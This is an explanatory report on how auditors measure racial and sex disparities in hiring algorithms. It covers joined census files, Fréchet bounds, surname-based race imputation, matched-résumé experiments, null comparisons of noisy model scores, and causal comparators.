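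Suppose a model screens 100 applicants in one occupation, 50 Black and 50 white. It rejects people with long employment gaps and selects 20 of the Black applicants and 30 of the white ones. The selection rates are 40% and 60%, a ratio of 0.67. In the joined file, race is assigned at random with equal odds, regardless of employment gaps, so the model selects about 50% of each group and the ratio is about 1.

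The assumption can also create a disparity. Suppose the model selects 40% of the 100 applicants in one occupation, where 80 are Black and 20 are white, and 60% of the 100 in another, where 20 are Black and 80 are white. The joined file gives selection rates of 44% for Black applicants and 56% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.79. But if the model actually selected 35 of the 80 Black applicants in the first occupation and 15 of the 20 in the second, the true rate would be 50% for both races.

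To test the assumption, an auditor would have to compare the employment gaps of Black and white people in the same occupation, but neither file records both race and employment gaps. More records of the same kind would not help. In the first example, the employer's file would show only that the model selects half of the applicants, and the census only that half of the people are Black, however many records each had. Those two facts are consistent with 20 Black and 30 white selections, 25 of each, or the reverse of the true result.

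Researchers can check the assumption of conditional independence when they have complete data. In a survey analysed in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), 28.0% of people gave a particular pair of answers, whereas the assumption implied 21.2%.

### What the files show without the assumption

Two separate files still rule some results out. Let *b* be the share of people in a category who are Black and *s* the share whom the model selects. The people who are both Black and selected cannot outnumber either group. If *b* and *s* add up to more than 1, the two groups must also overlap by at least the excess. So

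max(0, *b* + *s* − 1) ≤ *P*(Black and selected) ≤ min(*b*, *s*).

These are the Fréchet bounds, and dividing them by *b* gives the range for the Black selection rate. In the example, *b* and *s* are both 0.5, so the overlap lies between 0 and 0.5, and the Black selection rate lies between 0 and 1. The 50 selected applicants could all be white or all be Black.

More shared variables can narrow the range. Suppose both files also record each person's neighbourhood, Northside or Southside. Northside has 40 of the Black applicants and 10 of the white ones, and the model selects 18 people there. At most 10 of them can be white, so between 8 and 18 are Black. Southside has the other 10 Black applicants and 40 white ones, and the model selects 32 people, of whom between 0 and 10 are Black. Across both neighbourhoods, the model selects between 8 and 28 of the 50 Black applicants, or 16% to 56%.

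The last row of the table below shows a hypothetical case with more segregated neighbourhoods, each with 48 people of one race and 2 of the other. The model selects 20 people in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 30 in the mostly white one. The true ratio is 0.67 in every row.

| Shared variables | Ratio in the joined file | Possible Black selection rate | Possible ratio of Black to white rates |
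|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1.00 | 0–100% | 0 to unlimited |
| Occupation and neighbourhood, 80% one race | 0.71 | 16–56% | 0.19–1.27 |
| Occupation and neighbourhood, 96% one race | 0.69 | 36–44% | 0.56–0.79 |

In the last case, the auditor can report a ratio below 0.8 without assuming anything about employment gaps.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that two such files cannot determine the disparity exactly unless the shared variables perfectly predict either race or the outcome. For two groups, they also give a formula for the narrowest range of disparities the data allow. Segregated neighbourhoods narrow the range because they predict race. Variables that predict the outcome also narrow it, and may be more practical in hiring. If the model used only occupation and education, and the census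 recorded both, the shared variables would determine every decision and the range would shrink to a single value.

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which they knew the applicants' race. They calculated the range of disparities an auditor could have established from county, income or both. Every range contained the true disparity, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. County was more informative than income, and using both was barely better than using county alone.

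A second test used an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. The shared variables included genetic variants that are strongly related to both race and the right dose. This time the ranges were narrow enough to show that the algorithm recommended a high dose less often for Asian patients who needed it than for other patients who did. An employer's file is unlikely to contain anything as informative about both race and the outcome as those variants.

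The auditor could instead collect a small sample that has both variables. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) calls such a sample "glue". That study split 3,567 complete responses to a publisher's survey into two files, removing weekly reading hours from one and e-reader ownership from the other. The bounds on each combination of the two variables were still 16 to 17 percentage points wide. In the hiring example, race data for a random 100 Black and 100 white applicants in the occupation would show the 20-point gap, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The sample needs to be random because people who volunteer their race may differ from those who do not.

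### How joined files compare with real ones

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested joined files against real records. It used 1994 US census income data (45,222 people), COMPAS reoffending records (5,278) and German credit records (1,000). The researchers held back 30% of each dataset as real test records. They split the remaining records by column into an "internal" file, with the model's features and the true outcome, and an "external" file, with personal facts such as sex, race and age. The two files shared one column. The model to be audited was a decision tree trained on the internal file.

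They split each dataset in two ways, with a different shared column each time, and joined each split by three methods, producing 18 synthetic files. Two methods assume conditional independence given the shared column and differ only in where they get that column's proportions. The third assumes that people belong to hidden classes within which all the variables are independent.

The table shows how far the impact ratio in the synthetic data was from the ratio in the real test records. For comparison, it includes a file in which all variables are independent and a copy made by a generative adversarial network trained on the complete data, including sex and race.

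| Error in the impact ratio | Six joined files | All variables independent | Network with complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 0.063–0.144 | 0.390 | 0.003 |
| Census income, sex | 0.002–0.162 | 0.669 | 0.048 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.057 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016–0.079 | 0.138 | 0.351 |
| German credit, age | 0.170–0.218 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| German credit, sex | 0.015–0.068 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

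Ramineni and colleagues conclude that fairness measures from their synthetic data closely match those from real data. This is often true for COMPAS and for sex in the census data. But the error for race in the census data could easily change an audit's result, since an error of 0.144 is enough to turn a ratio of 0.67 into 0.81. On the German records, the joined files did no better overall than the file with no relationships.

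The best method also depended on whether the comparison was by sex or by race. In the census data, the hidden-class method had the smallest errors for race (0.063 and 0.079) but the largest for sex (0.154 and 0.162). An auditor without real records could not have known which method to use. The simpler methods probably did well on sex because the shared column was either marital status or whether the person was a spouse. If the model's sex gap arises mostly because more of the men in the data are married, a file joined on either column will reproduce the gap.

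Like Yuan and Wang's threshold, one of the study's other checks was too lenient. It measured how far the synthetic relation between race and income diverged from the real one, with zero meaning identical. The joined census files scored 0.002, and the file with no relationships scored only 0.005, although its impact ratio was off by 0.39.

A real case would probably be harder than these tests, in which both files came from the same people and used the same definitions. A census covers residents, not applicants, and its occupation codes may not match an employer's job titles. The method needs the racial mix within each shared category to be the same among applicants as in the census, which may not hold if, for example, the employer recruits mainly through referrals. The COMPAS files also shared the tool's risk score, which no census has.

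The study's motivating example is a bank auditing its loan model, and the study uses no hiring data. Its method can be applied to hiring, because an impact ratio is calculated the same way for loans and interviews, but its error sizes don't carry over, since they depend on how much of the disparity arises through the shared variables. Many hiring tools score the text of a CV or answers to a questionnaire, which share few variables with a census. Ramineni and colleagues also compared error rates between groups. Calculating these rates requires the true outcome for everyone, which employers don't have for applicants they rejected.

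In a companion paper with the same main title, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption and calculated the impact ratio for every joint distribution that fits both files, or for a fine grid of them. They simulated 25,000 audits with three yes-or-no variables. The true ratio always lay within the range of calculated ratios, but that range was 1.83 wide on average. The range for the difference in selection rates averaged 57 percentage points.

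They suggest using the average of the possible ratios as an estimate because it was only 0.01 too low on average. That figure is misleading because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The standard deviation of the error was 0.41, which is far too large for an audit with a threshold of 0.8. The range of possible ratios was more useful in one test on real census data, where every possible ratio for women was below 0.8.

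### Race guessed from surnames and addresses

Employers do have applicants' names and usually their addresses, and the US census publishes the racial mix of both surnames and small areas. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines the two. As *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains, it calculates

*P*(race | surname, area) ∝ *P*(surname | race) × *P*(race | area).

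Suppose 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people have a certain surname, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is 30% Black and 70% white. Multiplying each group's share of the area by its surname rate per 1,000 gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for Black people and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white people. The applicant's probability of being Black is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%.

According to Kallus and colleagues, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. New York City bans inferring race in the audits that Local Law 144 requires, but companies can use BISG in their own checks. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for AI systems that rank people and content. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members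 have stated their race, and those who did are not a random sample. The company combines their answers with BISG probabilities from 2010 census tables, never assigns anyone a single race, and deletes the individual estimates after use.

BISG assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. That is doubtful for a category as broad as "Asian", since Vietnamese and Indian Americans have different surnames and often live in different places. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) found that the errors within a subpopulation tend to go in the same direction, so they do not average out. The paper's correction adds voter-file data on where each surname occurs.

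Married names cause errors that mostly affect women. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, BISG estimates her race from his surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much less likely the method is to assign these women to their own race, and how much their outcomes differ from those of other women of that race. If these are 10%, 60 percentage points and 10 percentage points, the estimated selection rate is off by about 0.6 percentage points. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that the usual margins of error do not cover mistakes in the race probabilities.

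Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong disparity, and the direction of the error depends on how the auditor uses them. In the earlier example, an auditor who labels everyone with the more likely race counts all 50 people in Northside as Black and all 50 in Southside as white. The selection rates are then 36% for Black people and 64% for white people, a ratio of 0.56, while the true ratio is 0.67. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers have seen guessed labels exaggerate disparities in practice. If the auditor instead counts each person in Northside as 80% Black and 20% white, and the reverse in Southside, the ratio is 0.71, the same as in the joined file. Chen and colleagues show that the error in this weighted estimate comes from any relation between race and selection that remains among people with the same surname and area. The estimate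 is therefore unbiased only under the same conditional independence assumption as before.

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, also find that BISG's errors generally make disparities look smaller. They replace the assumption with another: among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Take two equally common surnames in one neighbourhood. People with one surname are 80% Black and the model selects 44% of them. People with the other are 20% Black and the model selects 56%. The weighted estimate is 46% for Black people and 54% for white people, a ratio of 0.87. Under McCartan and colleagues' assumption, the two groups differ only in their racial mix, so the Black rate *B* and the white rate *W* must satisfy

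0.8*B* + 0.2*W* = 0.44 and 0.2*B* + 0.8*W* = 0.56.

The solution is 40% and 60%, a ratio of 0.67.

This is the more plausible assumption for a model that isn't given names. But a model that is given names and scores people with the first surname lower, whatever their race, could produce exactly the same 44% and 56%. In that case the right answer would be 0.87, not 0.67. An auditor can't tell which is true from the selection records alone, but one who can run the model can change the surname on a record and see whether the score changes.

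## Matched résumés that differ only in a signal of sex or race

Changing the surname on a record and scoring it again is a small version of the correspondence experiment, which economists have long run on employers. Researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications that differ in a signal of race or sex, and count the replies. Auditors of selection models submit matched résumés to the model instead of to an employer.

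### From employers to models

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They started with real résumés that job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each one for use in the other city by substituting local schools and employers. They sorted these résumés into a stronger and a weaker set and added extras, such as an honour or a foreign language, to the stronger ones.

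To choose names, the researchers searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many people did not perceive them that way, so the researchers dropped them. In response to most job advertisements, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh.

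Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.67. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as about eight more years of experience. Because the names were random, differences in the rest of the résumés cannot explain the gap. (Data from such experiments can also help to correct past hiring decisions that a model would otherwise learn from.)

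An audit of a model follows the same steps. The auditor chooses base résumés, makes one version of each for every signal being compared, runs the model on all the versions, and compares the scores, ranks or selections given to versions of the same résumé. Employers might have noticed two matching résumés, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different ones and compare averages. But a model can score both versions of one résumé, so the auditor observes both *f*(man, *x*) and *f*(woman, *x*) for the same *x*.

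With matched résumés, the auditor does not need a statistical copy of the applicants, an assumption about how race relates to employment gaps, or a guess at anyone's race. The auditor can also see the score behind a decision, which employers do not reveal, and can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. The difference between the two outputs is the model's response to the signal, at least if the model always gives the same résumé the same score. Calling that response an effect of sex or race requires further assumptions.

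### What a name signals

A name can signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. Employers might have reacted to "Lakisha" as a sign of a poor family. To check, the researchers compared each first name's callback rate with the education of mothers whose children had that name, and found little relation. They also reasoned that if employers were reacting to class, a good address should have helped applicants with Black names more than those with white names, but it did not.

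The experiment also does not show how employers treat the many Black Americans whose names do not suggest their race. Some employers may have missed the signal in the names, in which case the gap understates how differently employers treat applicants they believe to be Black.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) took 572 real CVs without names, from 11 occupations, and added one line at the top of each. To compare names with plain statements, they made the line either a name or a stated trait, such as "Ethnicity: Asian". The models they tested included JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Each CV received a score out of 100 for how well it fitted a job.

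For some groups, a name and an explicit statement had different effects on JEV's scores, which suggests that they did not convey the same thing. Stating that a candidate was Asian rather than white lowered the score by only 0.02 points, but an Asian name lowered it by 0.11 points compared with a white name. Stating that a candidate came from Africa rather than North America raised the score by 0.37 points, while an African name raised it by only 0.11. These effects are tiny, but they show that the choice of signal can change the result even when the model and the CVs stay the same.

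Ul Haq and colleagues caution that names can also convey nationality, class or age. They generated the names with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model that they also tested, and in most comparisons they gave each CV only two names per group. An auditor can learn more by using many names per group. If two Black names produce scores as far apart as a Black name and a white one, something besides race is probably affecting the scores.

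Stating the trait outright avoids some of these problems, but few real applicants write their ethnicity at the top of a CV. A model may respond differently to such a line than to the hints that real CVs contain, such as a school, a language or membership of an association.

### What identical résumés hold fixed

Real groups of applicants differ in more than the signal. If a model disadvantages women through a feature that the test holds fixed, the test will not detect it.

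This matters when companies use matched résumés to comply with New York's rule. The OECD's *FairNow*, a case study in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes a service for employers with too little historical data. The company FairNow builds résumés from templates covering a range of jobs and seniority levels. It adds details that link each résumé to a race and gender and keeps everything related to the candidate's ability the same. As a result, "differences in model scores can be attributed to the candidate's demographic attributes", according to the case study.

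The claim is reasonable if "demographic attributes" means the details that FairNow added, and if the scores do not vary by chance. But New York's rule requires an impact ratio, and a ratio calculated from matched résumés measures something different from one calculated from real applicants. In the earlier example, Model A selects on unbroken employment, and Model B subtracts points from records marked "female". Suppose an auditor makes matched résumés from the records of the 100 women who applied to each.

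| | Impact ratio for women, real applicants | Impact ratio for women, matched résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Model A selects 20 of the women's records whether they are marked "male" or "female", so it now passes. Model B selects 40 when they are marked "male" and 30 when they are marked "female", so it now fails. Each model passes one test and fails the other, and an employer could report either figure as the impact ratio. The published summary must disclose the use of test data, but a job applicant would need to know how the two tests differ to interpret the number.

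The limits the OECD case study lists are about realism. The résumés may lack some of the variety of real applications and may lag behind changes in who applies. More realistic templates would not help with Model A because the two versions of each résumé would still have the same work history. An auditor needs a causal model to decide whether the work history should change along with the sex.

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses to résumés at random, so applicants with Black names had addresses in wealthier, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods as often as those with white names. Applicants with such addresses received more callbacks, but this preference added nothing to the 3.2-point gap between the groups. It would probably add to the gap among real applicants, whose neighbourhoods are not random.

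Identical résumés can also be untypical of one group. Suppose a model for warehouse jobs deducts 10 points from women who have a forklift licence and nothing from other women. An auditor whose base résumés all include the licence will report an effect of 10 points, which is correct for women who have one. But if only 4% of the women who apply have the licence, the average effect on all women who apply is 0.4 points.

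### The quality of the base résumé

Even a model that always applies the same penalty to certain names can pass or fail an audit depending on how good the base résumés are. One example is a model that deducts 3 points for one set of names and selects everyone who scores at least 70.

| Score with the other names | Score after the deduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 82 | The model selects both versions |
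| 71 | 68 | The model selects only one version |
| 60 | 57 | The model rejects both versions |

The signal changes the decision only for résumés that would otherwise score between 70 and just under 73. An auditor who uses 100 résumés that score 85 will therefore find no difference in selection and an impact ratio of 1. If the 100 résumés score 71 instead, every decision flips and the ratio is 0.

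An auditor who can read the scores will find the 3-point deduction at every level of résumé quality. An auditor who sees only the shortlist needs base résumés of varied quality, with plenty near the cutoff. Template résumés written to look like good matches for the job may all score so far above the cutoff that the deduction doesn't change who is shortlisted.

Economists have argued about a deeper version of this problem since 1993, when James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised experiments on employers. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets out their argument and a reply. An employer who reads a résumé also has to consider qualities that are not on it. Suppose these unseen qualities are equally good on average for Black and white applicants, but the employer believes they vary more among white applicants. The employer will then expect both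 exceptional and very poor unseen qualities more often among white applicants. This favours white applicants when the résumés are weak, because only exceptional unseen qualities can make up for a weak résumé. It favours Black applicants when the résumés are strong, because only very poor unseen qualities can outweigh a strong one.

In Neumark's model, the employer interviews an applicant if visible and unseen quality together exceed a cutoff *c*. If the unseen part follows a normal distribution, the share of applicants who get an interview is

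Φ((*q* + γ − *c*) / σ),

where *q* is the quality visible on the résumé, γ is the adjustment the employer makes for race (negative if it is a penalty), σ is the standard deviation of the unseen qualities in the applicant's group, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations. Suppose that *c* is 70, that σ is 8 for white applicants and 4 for Black applicants, and that the employer makes no adjustment for race at all.

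| Quality visible on the résumé | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 31% | 16% |
| 74 | 69% | 84% |

A researcher who sent only the weaker résumé would report a 15-point penalty for Black applicants, while one who sent only the stronger résumé would report a 15-point advantage. A real penalty could likewise disappear at some level of résumé quality.

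Neumark's solution is to send out résumés of different quality and compare how strongly each group's interview rate responds. In the example, raising the visible quality from 66 to 74 moves *z* from −0.5 to 0.5 for white applicants and from −1 to 1 for Black applicants. The same eight points have twice the effect for Black applicants, so σ must be half as large for them. The researcher can then use σ to solve for γ and get the correct answer of 0.

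The method assumes that a given credential raises the employer's estimate of an applicant's productivity equally for both races. If employers discount Black applicants' credentials, the estimate of σ for Black applicants will be too large. Researchers who vary several credentials can partly test the assumption, because a difference in σ alone would change the effects of all of them in the same proportion.

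Bertrand and Mullainathan's data fit this approach because their résumés had two levels of quality. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark notes that the weaker response for Black names is consistent with a larger σ for Black applicants. In his model, callback rates this low mean that the résumés were below the cutoff, where a larger σ raises the chance of a callback. So if his assumption holds, the raw gap in callbacks understates the penalty for a Black name.

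The critique is much weaker against an audit of a model that scores only the text of a résumé. The auditor has the same text, so there are no unseen qualities to account for. If a model favoured white names among weak résumés and Black names among strong ones, that would be its real behaviour, and an auditor would find it by varying résumé quality. But the same arithmetic applies if the model's scores vary by chance and vary more for one set of names. The group with the more variable scores would be selected more often when the average score is below the cutoff, and less often when it is above. Neumark had to infer σ from callbacks, whereas an auditor can measure a model's variability by scoring the same résumé repeatedly.

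### Null comparisons

A null comparison scores unchanged résumés again. Any differences between the scores are noise, and a difference between two versions of a résumé gives little evidence of a sex or race effect unless it is clearly larger than that noise.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation published in July 2026, shows why auditors of commercial tools need this check. The campaign group tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. For each of two jobs, technologist and legal officer, it created ten identical listings and ten test candidates with the same CV. In one test, each candidate applied to a different listing, and in a second, all ten applied to the same one. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.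 An auditor who had put a man's name on one of those CVs and a woman's name on another could have mistaken this variation for discrimination against either sex.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured the random variation in the models' scores before they tested for bias. They scored the 572 unchanged CVs seven times with each of four models: the decision models JEV and Laya, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each job, they listed the five CVs with the highest average scores and calculated what share of them a single run left out of its top five. They then added a name or a trait to one CV at a time, kept the competing CVs' scores fixed, and counted how many of the original top five dropped out.

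| | Standard deviation of a CV's score over seven runs | Top-five CVs left out by a single run, no changes | Top-five CVs that dropped out after a line was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.00 | 0.0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0.0–8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |

The null comparison makes Luna's results less alarming. Its shortlist changed by about 30% even when no CV was edited. Adding the word "Asian" removed half of the top-five CVs from the shortlist, and adding "White" removed 39%. Sol's shortlists changed less after an edit than between runs, probably in part because the two measures treat tied scores differently.

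Noise can also hide a real effect. The difference between two of Luna's scores for the same CV has a standard deviation of about 4.11 × √2, or 5.8 points. Averaging over 572 CVs gives a standard error of about 5.8 / √572, or 0.24 points, so one round of scoring can reliably detect only average effects of about half a point or more. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.06 points for JEV. This is why JEV's 0.12-point advantage for candidates labelled "female" was statistically significant and Luna's 0.33-point advantage was not. Neither OpenAI model showed a statistically significant effect on average scores or ranks, but Ul Haq and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the models are unbiased. Scoring each version many times and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

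Re-scoring unchanged CVs is not always a sufficient control. Laya gave unchanged CVs exactly the same scores every time, but adding a sex label lowered a CV's rank whichever sex it named, by an average of 1.15 places for "female" and 1.26 for "male". Its ranking was mostly reacting to the extra line. An auditor therefore has to compare the two labelled versions with each other, not with the original, and ideally include an edit unrelated to sex or race. Perfectly consistent scores also don't show that a model is good, since Laya did little better than chance at recognising suitable candidates in a separate test.

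A null comparison could also settle a puzzle in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026). The study used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to score synthetic Mexican CVs from 1 to 10 in groups of ten, with about 2,350 CVs for each of six occupations. It then swapped the first name and stated gender on every CV, shuffled the CVs into new groups and scored them again.

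| Change in score | Women's CVs relabelled as men's | Men's CVs relabelled as women's | Implied advantage of the female label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officer | −0.106 | +0.073 | 0.09 |
| Software developer | −0.059 | +0.094 | 0.08 |
| Truck driver | +0.151 | +0.066 | −0.04 |
| Nurse | −0.255 | +0.253 | 0.25 |
| Primary school teacher | −0.298 | +0.245 | 0.27 |
| Cleaning supervisor | −0.171 | +0.117 | 0.14 |

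In five occupations, scores rose when the researchers relabelled men as women and fell when they relabelled women as men. For truck drivers, scores rose in both directions, which a simple preference for one sex cannot explain. The increase was larger for women relabelled as men, which Cruz and colleagues interpret as a sign that GPT-4o favours men in this job.

But suppose that every truck driver's CV scored *r* points higher in the second round for reasons unrelated to gender, and that a male label adds *g* points. Then *g* + *r* = 0.151 and −*g* + *r* = 0.066, which gives *r* = 0.11 and *g* = 0.04. On this reading, most of the increase came from the second round of scoring, and the advantage for men is small enough to be due to chance. The last column of the table gives the result of the same correction for every occupation. The correction assumes that the label has the same effect on both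 sets of CVs, which is reasonable because the researchers generated the CVs' other contents without regard to gender. Re-scoring some truck drivers' CVs in the second round without changing them would measure *r* directly.

### Twins written by language models

An auditor can insert a name into a résumé with one line of code. Some signals of sex run through the whole text, so auditors have begun to use language models to rewrite the résumé. Rewriting makes it harder to be sure that only the signal has changed.

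*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built at Malt, a freelancer marketplace. A language model wrote 4,019 profiles, based on patterns in 660,000 real ones. Another wrote "counterfactual twins" for 669 of them, in five languages, changing only pronouns, grammatical endings and job titles. In French, for example, "un consultant expérimenté" became "une consultante expérimentée". A researcher checked every twin for mistakes, such as changing a technical term or the gender of someone else in the text. The twins leave out names and career gaps.

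The team then tested 11 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Profiles were ranked by how close their numbers were to those of a client's project description, with each version of a profile ranked against the same unchanged competitors. In English and Dutch, the two versions ranked less than one place apart on average for every model. In French, Spanish and German, they were typically 100 or more places apart. The largest average gap was 525 places, for E5 (base) in French. When at least one version of a French profile made that model's top ten, both did only 20% of the time.

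English has few gendered forms, so the English twins were nearly identical to the originals and the models had almost nothing to respond to. A test with names might have given a different result. The French twins differ from the originals in many words at once, so the contrast between the languages doesn't show that the models are fair in English and unfair in French. Large shifts also don't always indicate bias against one sex. Jouanneau and colleagues score the direction of the shifts from −1, where every shift favours the masculine version, to 1, where every shift favours the feminine one. In French, E5 (base) scored −0.99. Arctic Embed (m) moved profiles by 162 places on average but scored −0.03, so its shifts nearly cancelled out. Twins with equally extensive edits that left gender alone would help to show how much of that movement any rewriting would cause.

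In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) automated even more of the process for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language-model agent writes base résumés with no name, age or other personal details. Some are meant to suit the job and others are not, so the audit can detect a model that promotes unqualified people as well as one that demotes qualified people. The agent then writes variants that add personal details without changing the qualifications. The researchers demonstrated the method with 100 base candidates for each of five jobs and nine variants of each candidate. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

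Those results are less reassuring than they appear because each variant combines several traits and none changes sex alone. The variant with the largest change in ranking describes an older woman with a disability, while the reference candidate is a young man without one. The result does not show whether age, sex or disability was responsible for the change.

The ranking method can also miss the most obvious kind of discrimination, in which the model deducts the same number of points from every candidate in a variant. Because the method ranks these candidates only against each other, their order would not change, and eight of the nine measures would be the same as for the base résumés. Only the average score would show the deduction. In the demonstration, the average scores rose by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking each variant against unchanged competitors, as Jouanneau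 and colleagues and Ul Haq and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

Yashwant and colleagues recognise that the agent might accidentally strengthen or weaken a résumé while adding the personal details. They propose to check for this by comparing the ranking model's scores for the base résumé and the variant, but the audit uses the same score difference to measure bias. If a variant scores lower, the check cannot show whether the agent weakened the résumé or the ranking model penalised the trait. People could tell which happened by comparing the qualifications in both versions with the personal details hidden.

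A model may also favour text like its own. Yashwant and colleagues recommend writing résumés with one family of models and scoring them with another. Privacy International found that both platforms it tested gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT than to those written by people, although the ChatGPT versions did not name employers or universities. This preference need not favour either sex, because it applies to both versions of a résumé. But it can raise both scores so far above the cutoff that a deduction for one set of names no longer changes who is selected.

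### Why audits disagree about who benefits

GPT-4o gave women's CVs higher scores in five of six occupations, while E5 (base) ranked masculine profiles higher in French, Spanish and German. These results are compatible because the materials differed in nearly every way. Cruz and colleagues stated each candidate's gender, changed the first name to match, and asked a general-purpose language model to act as a recruiter. Jouanneau and colleagues left gender unstated, switched words between masculine and feminine forms, and measured how well the text matched a project description. Citing earlier research, they suggest that masculine profiles may rank higher because embedding models represent feminine job titles less accurately than masculine ones. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may score women higher because it includes adjustments meant to counteract bias against them, though their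 experiment cannot confirm this.

How a score is requested may also matter. Ul Haq and colleagues scored each CV on its own against seven criteria, such as whether it showed the required skills, and combined the answers with fixed weights. On a 100-point scale, JEV's average score was only 0.16 points higher for women's names than for men's and 0.24 points higher for Black names than for white ones. Cruz and colleagues asked for one overall score from 1 to 10, which leaves more room for a general impression. The female label raised scores for nurses and teachers by about a quarter of a point.

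The result also depends on which occupations are audited. An audit of nurses alone would have found a large advantage for women in GPT-4o's scores, while an audit of truck drivers alone would have found none. Small differences in average scores can also produce large differences in selection rates when few applicants are selected. When Cruz and colleagues selected the top 11% of CVs across all six occupations, they selected 12.3% of the women and 9.7% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.78 for men.

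Comparisons with human recruiters depend just as much on the task. The 11% cutoff came from an earlier field experiment in Mexico. Among applicants who sent no photograph, employers called back 12.1% of women and 9.9% of men, almost the same as GPT-4o's simulated rates. But in another Mexican study, students picking the best of four CVs for a financial manager's job chose a man's CV 77% of the time, whereas women made up 56% of GPT-4o's top quarter of candidates for chief financial officer.

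Ul Haq and colleagues cite research suggesting that patterns of bias have shifted in models released after 2024, sometimes in favour of groups that earlier models disadvantaged. A vendor could therefore reverse a disparity just by replacing the language model in its hiring tool, and an audit of the old version would not reveal the change.

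## Causal models of how a record would differ under another sex or race

Matched résumés keep the work history fixed, but a woman with eight years of experience might have had ten if she were a man. A model that rewards experience would then have scored her higher, even if sex is not one of its inputs. To include such effects, an auditor needs a causal model of how her record would have differed if she were a man.

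### Two comparators

In a discrimination case, the comparator is the real or hypothetical person whose treatment is compared with the claimant's. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A *ceteris paribus* comparator ("all else being equal") has the claimant's record and differs only in sex or race. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments") has the record the claimant would have had if her sex or race had not affected it.

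Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a university that grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It turns down Clara, a mother who has published 12 papers. It also turns down Mike, who has published 12, so Clara has no case if Mike is the comparator. But research on academic careers has found that parenthood holds back women's work more than men's. If Clara published six fewer papers because of motherhood, the right comparator is someone like Vincent, who published 18 and got tenure. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider the choice of comparator a moral judgement about what makes two people similar, and they do not argue that one is always better.

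They tried both comparators on the records of 21,790 applicants to US law schools. In their test, an imaginary school admitted people on a weighted sum of college grades and admission test score. For each non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rate of the most similar non-white applicants with that of a group of white applicants, and counted a case of discrimination if the difference was statistically significant. In the *ceteris paribus* version, the white applicants resembled the applicant's actual record. In the *mutatis mutandis* version, they resembled the record that a causal model predicted for the applicant as a white person. The researchers then repeated the test for women and men.

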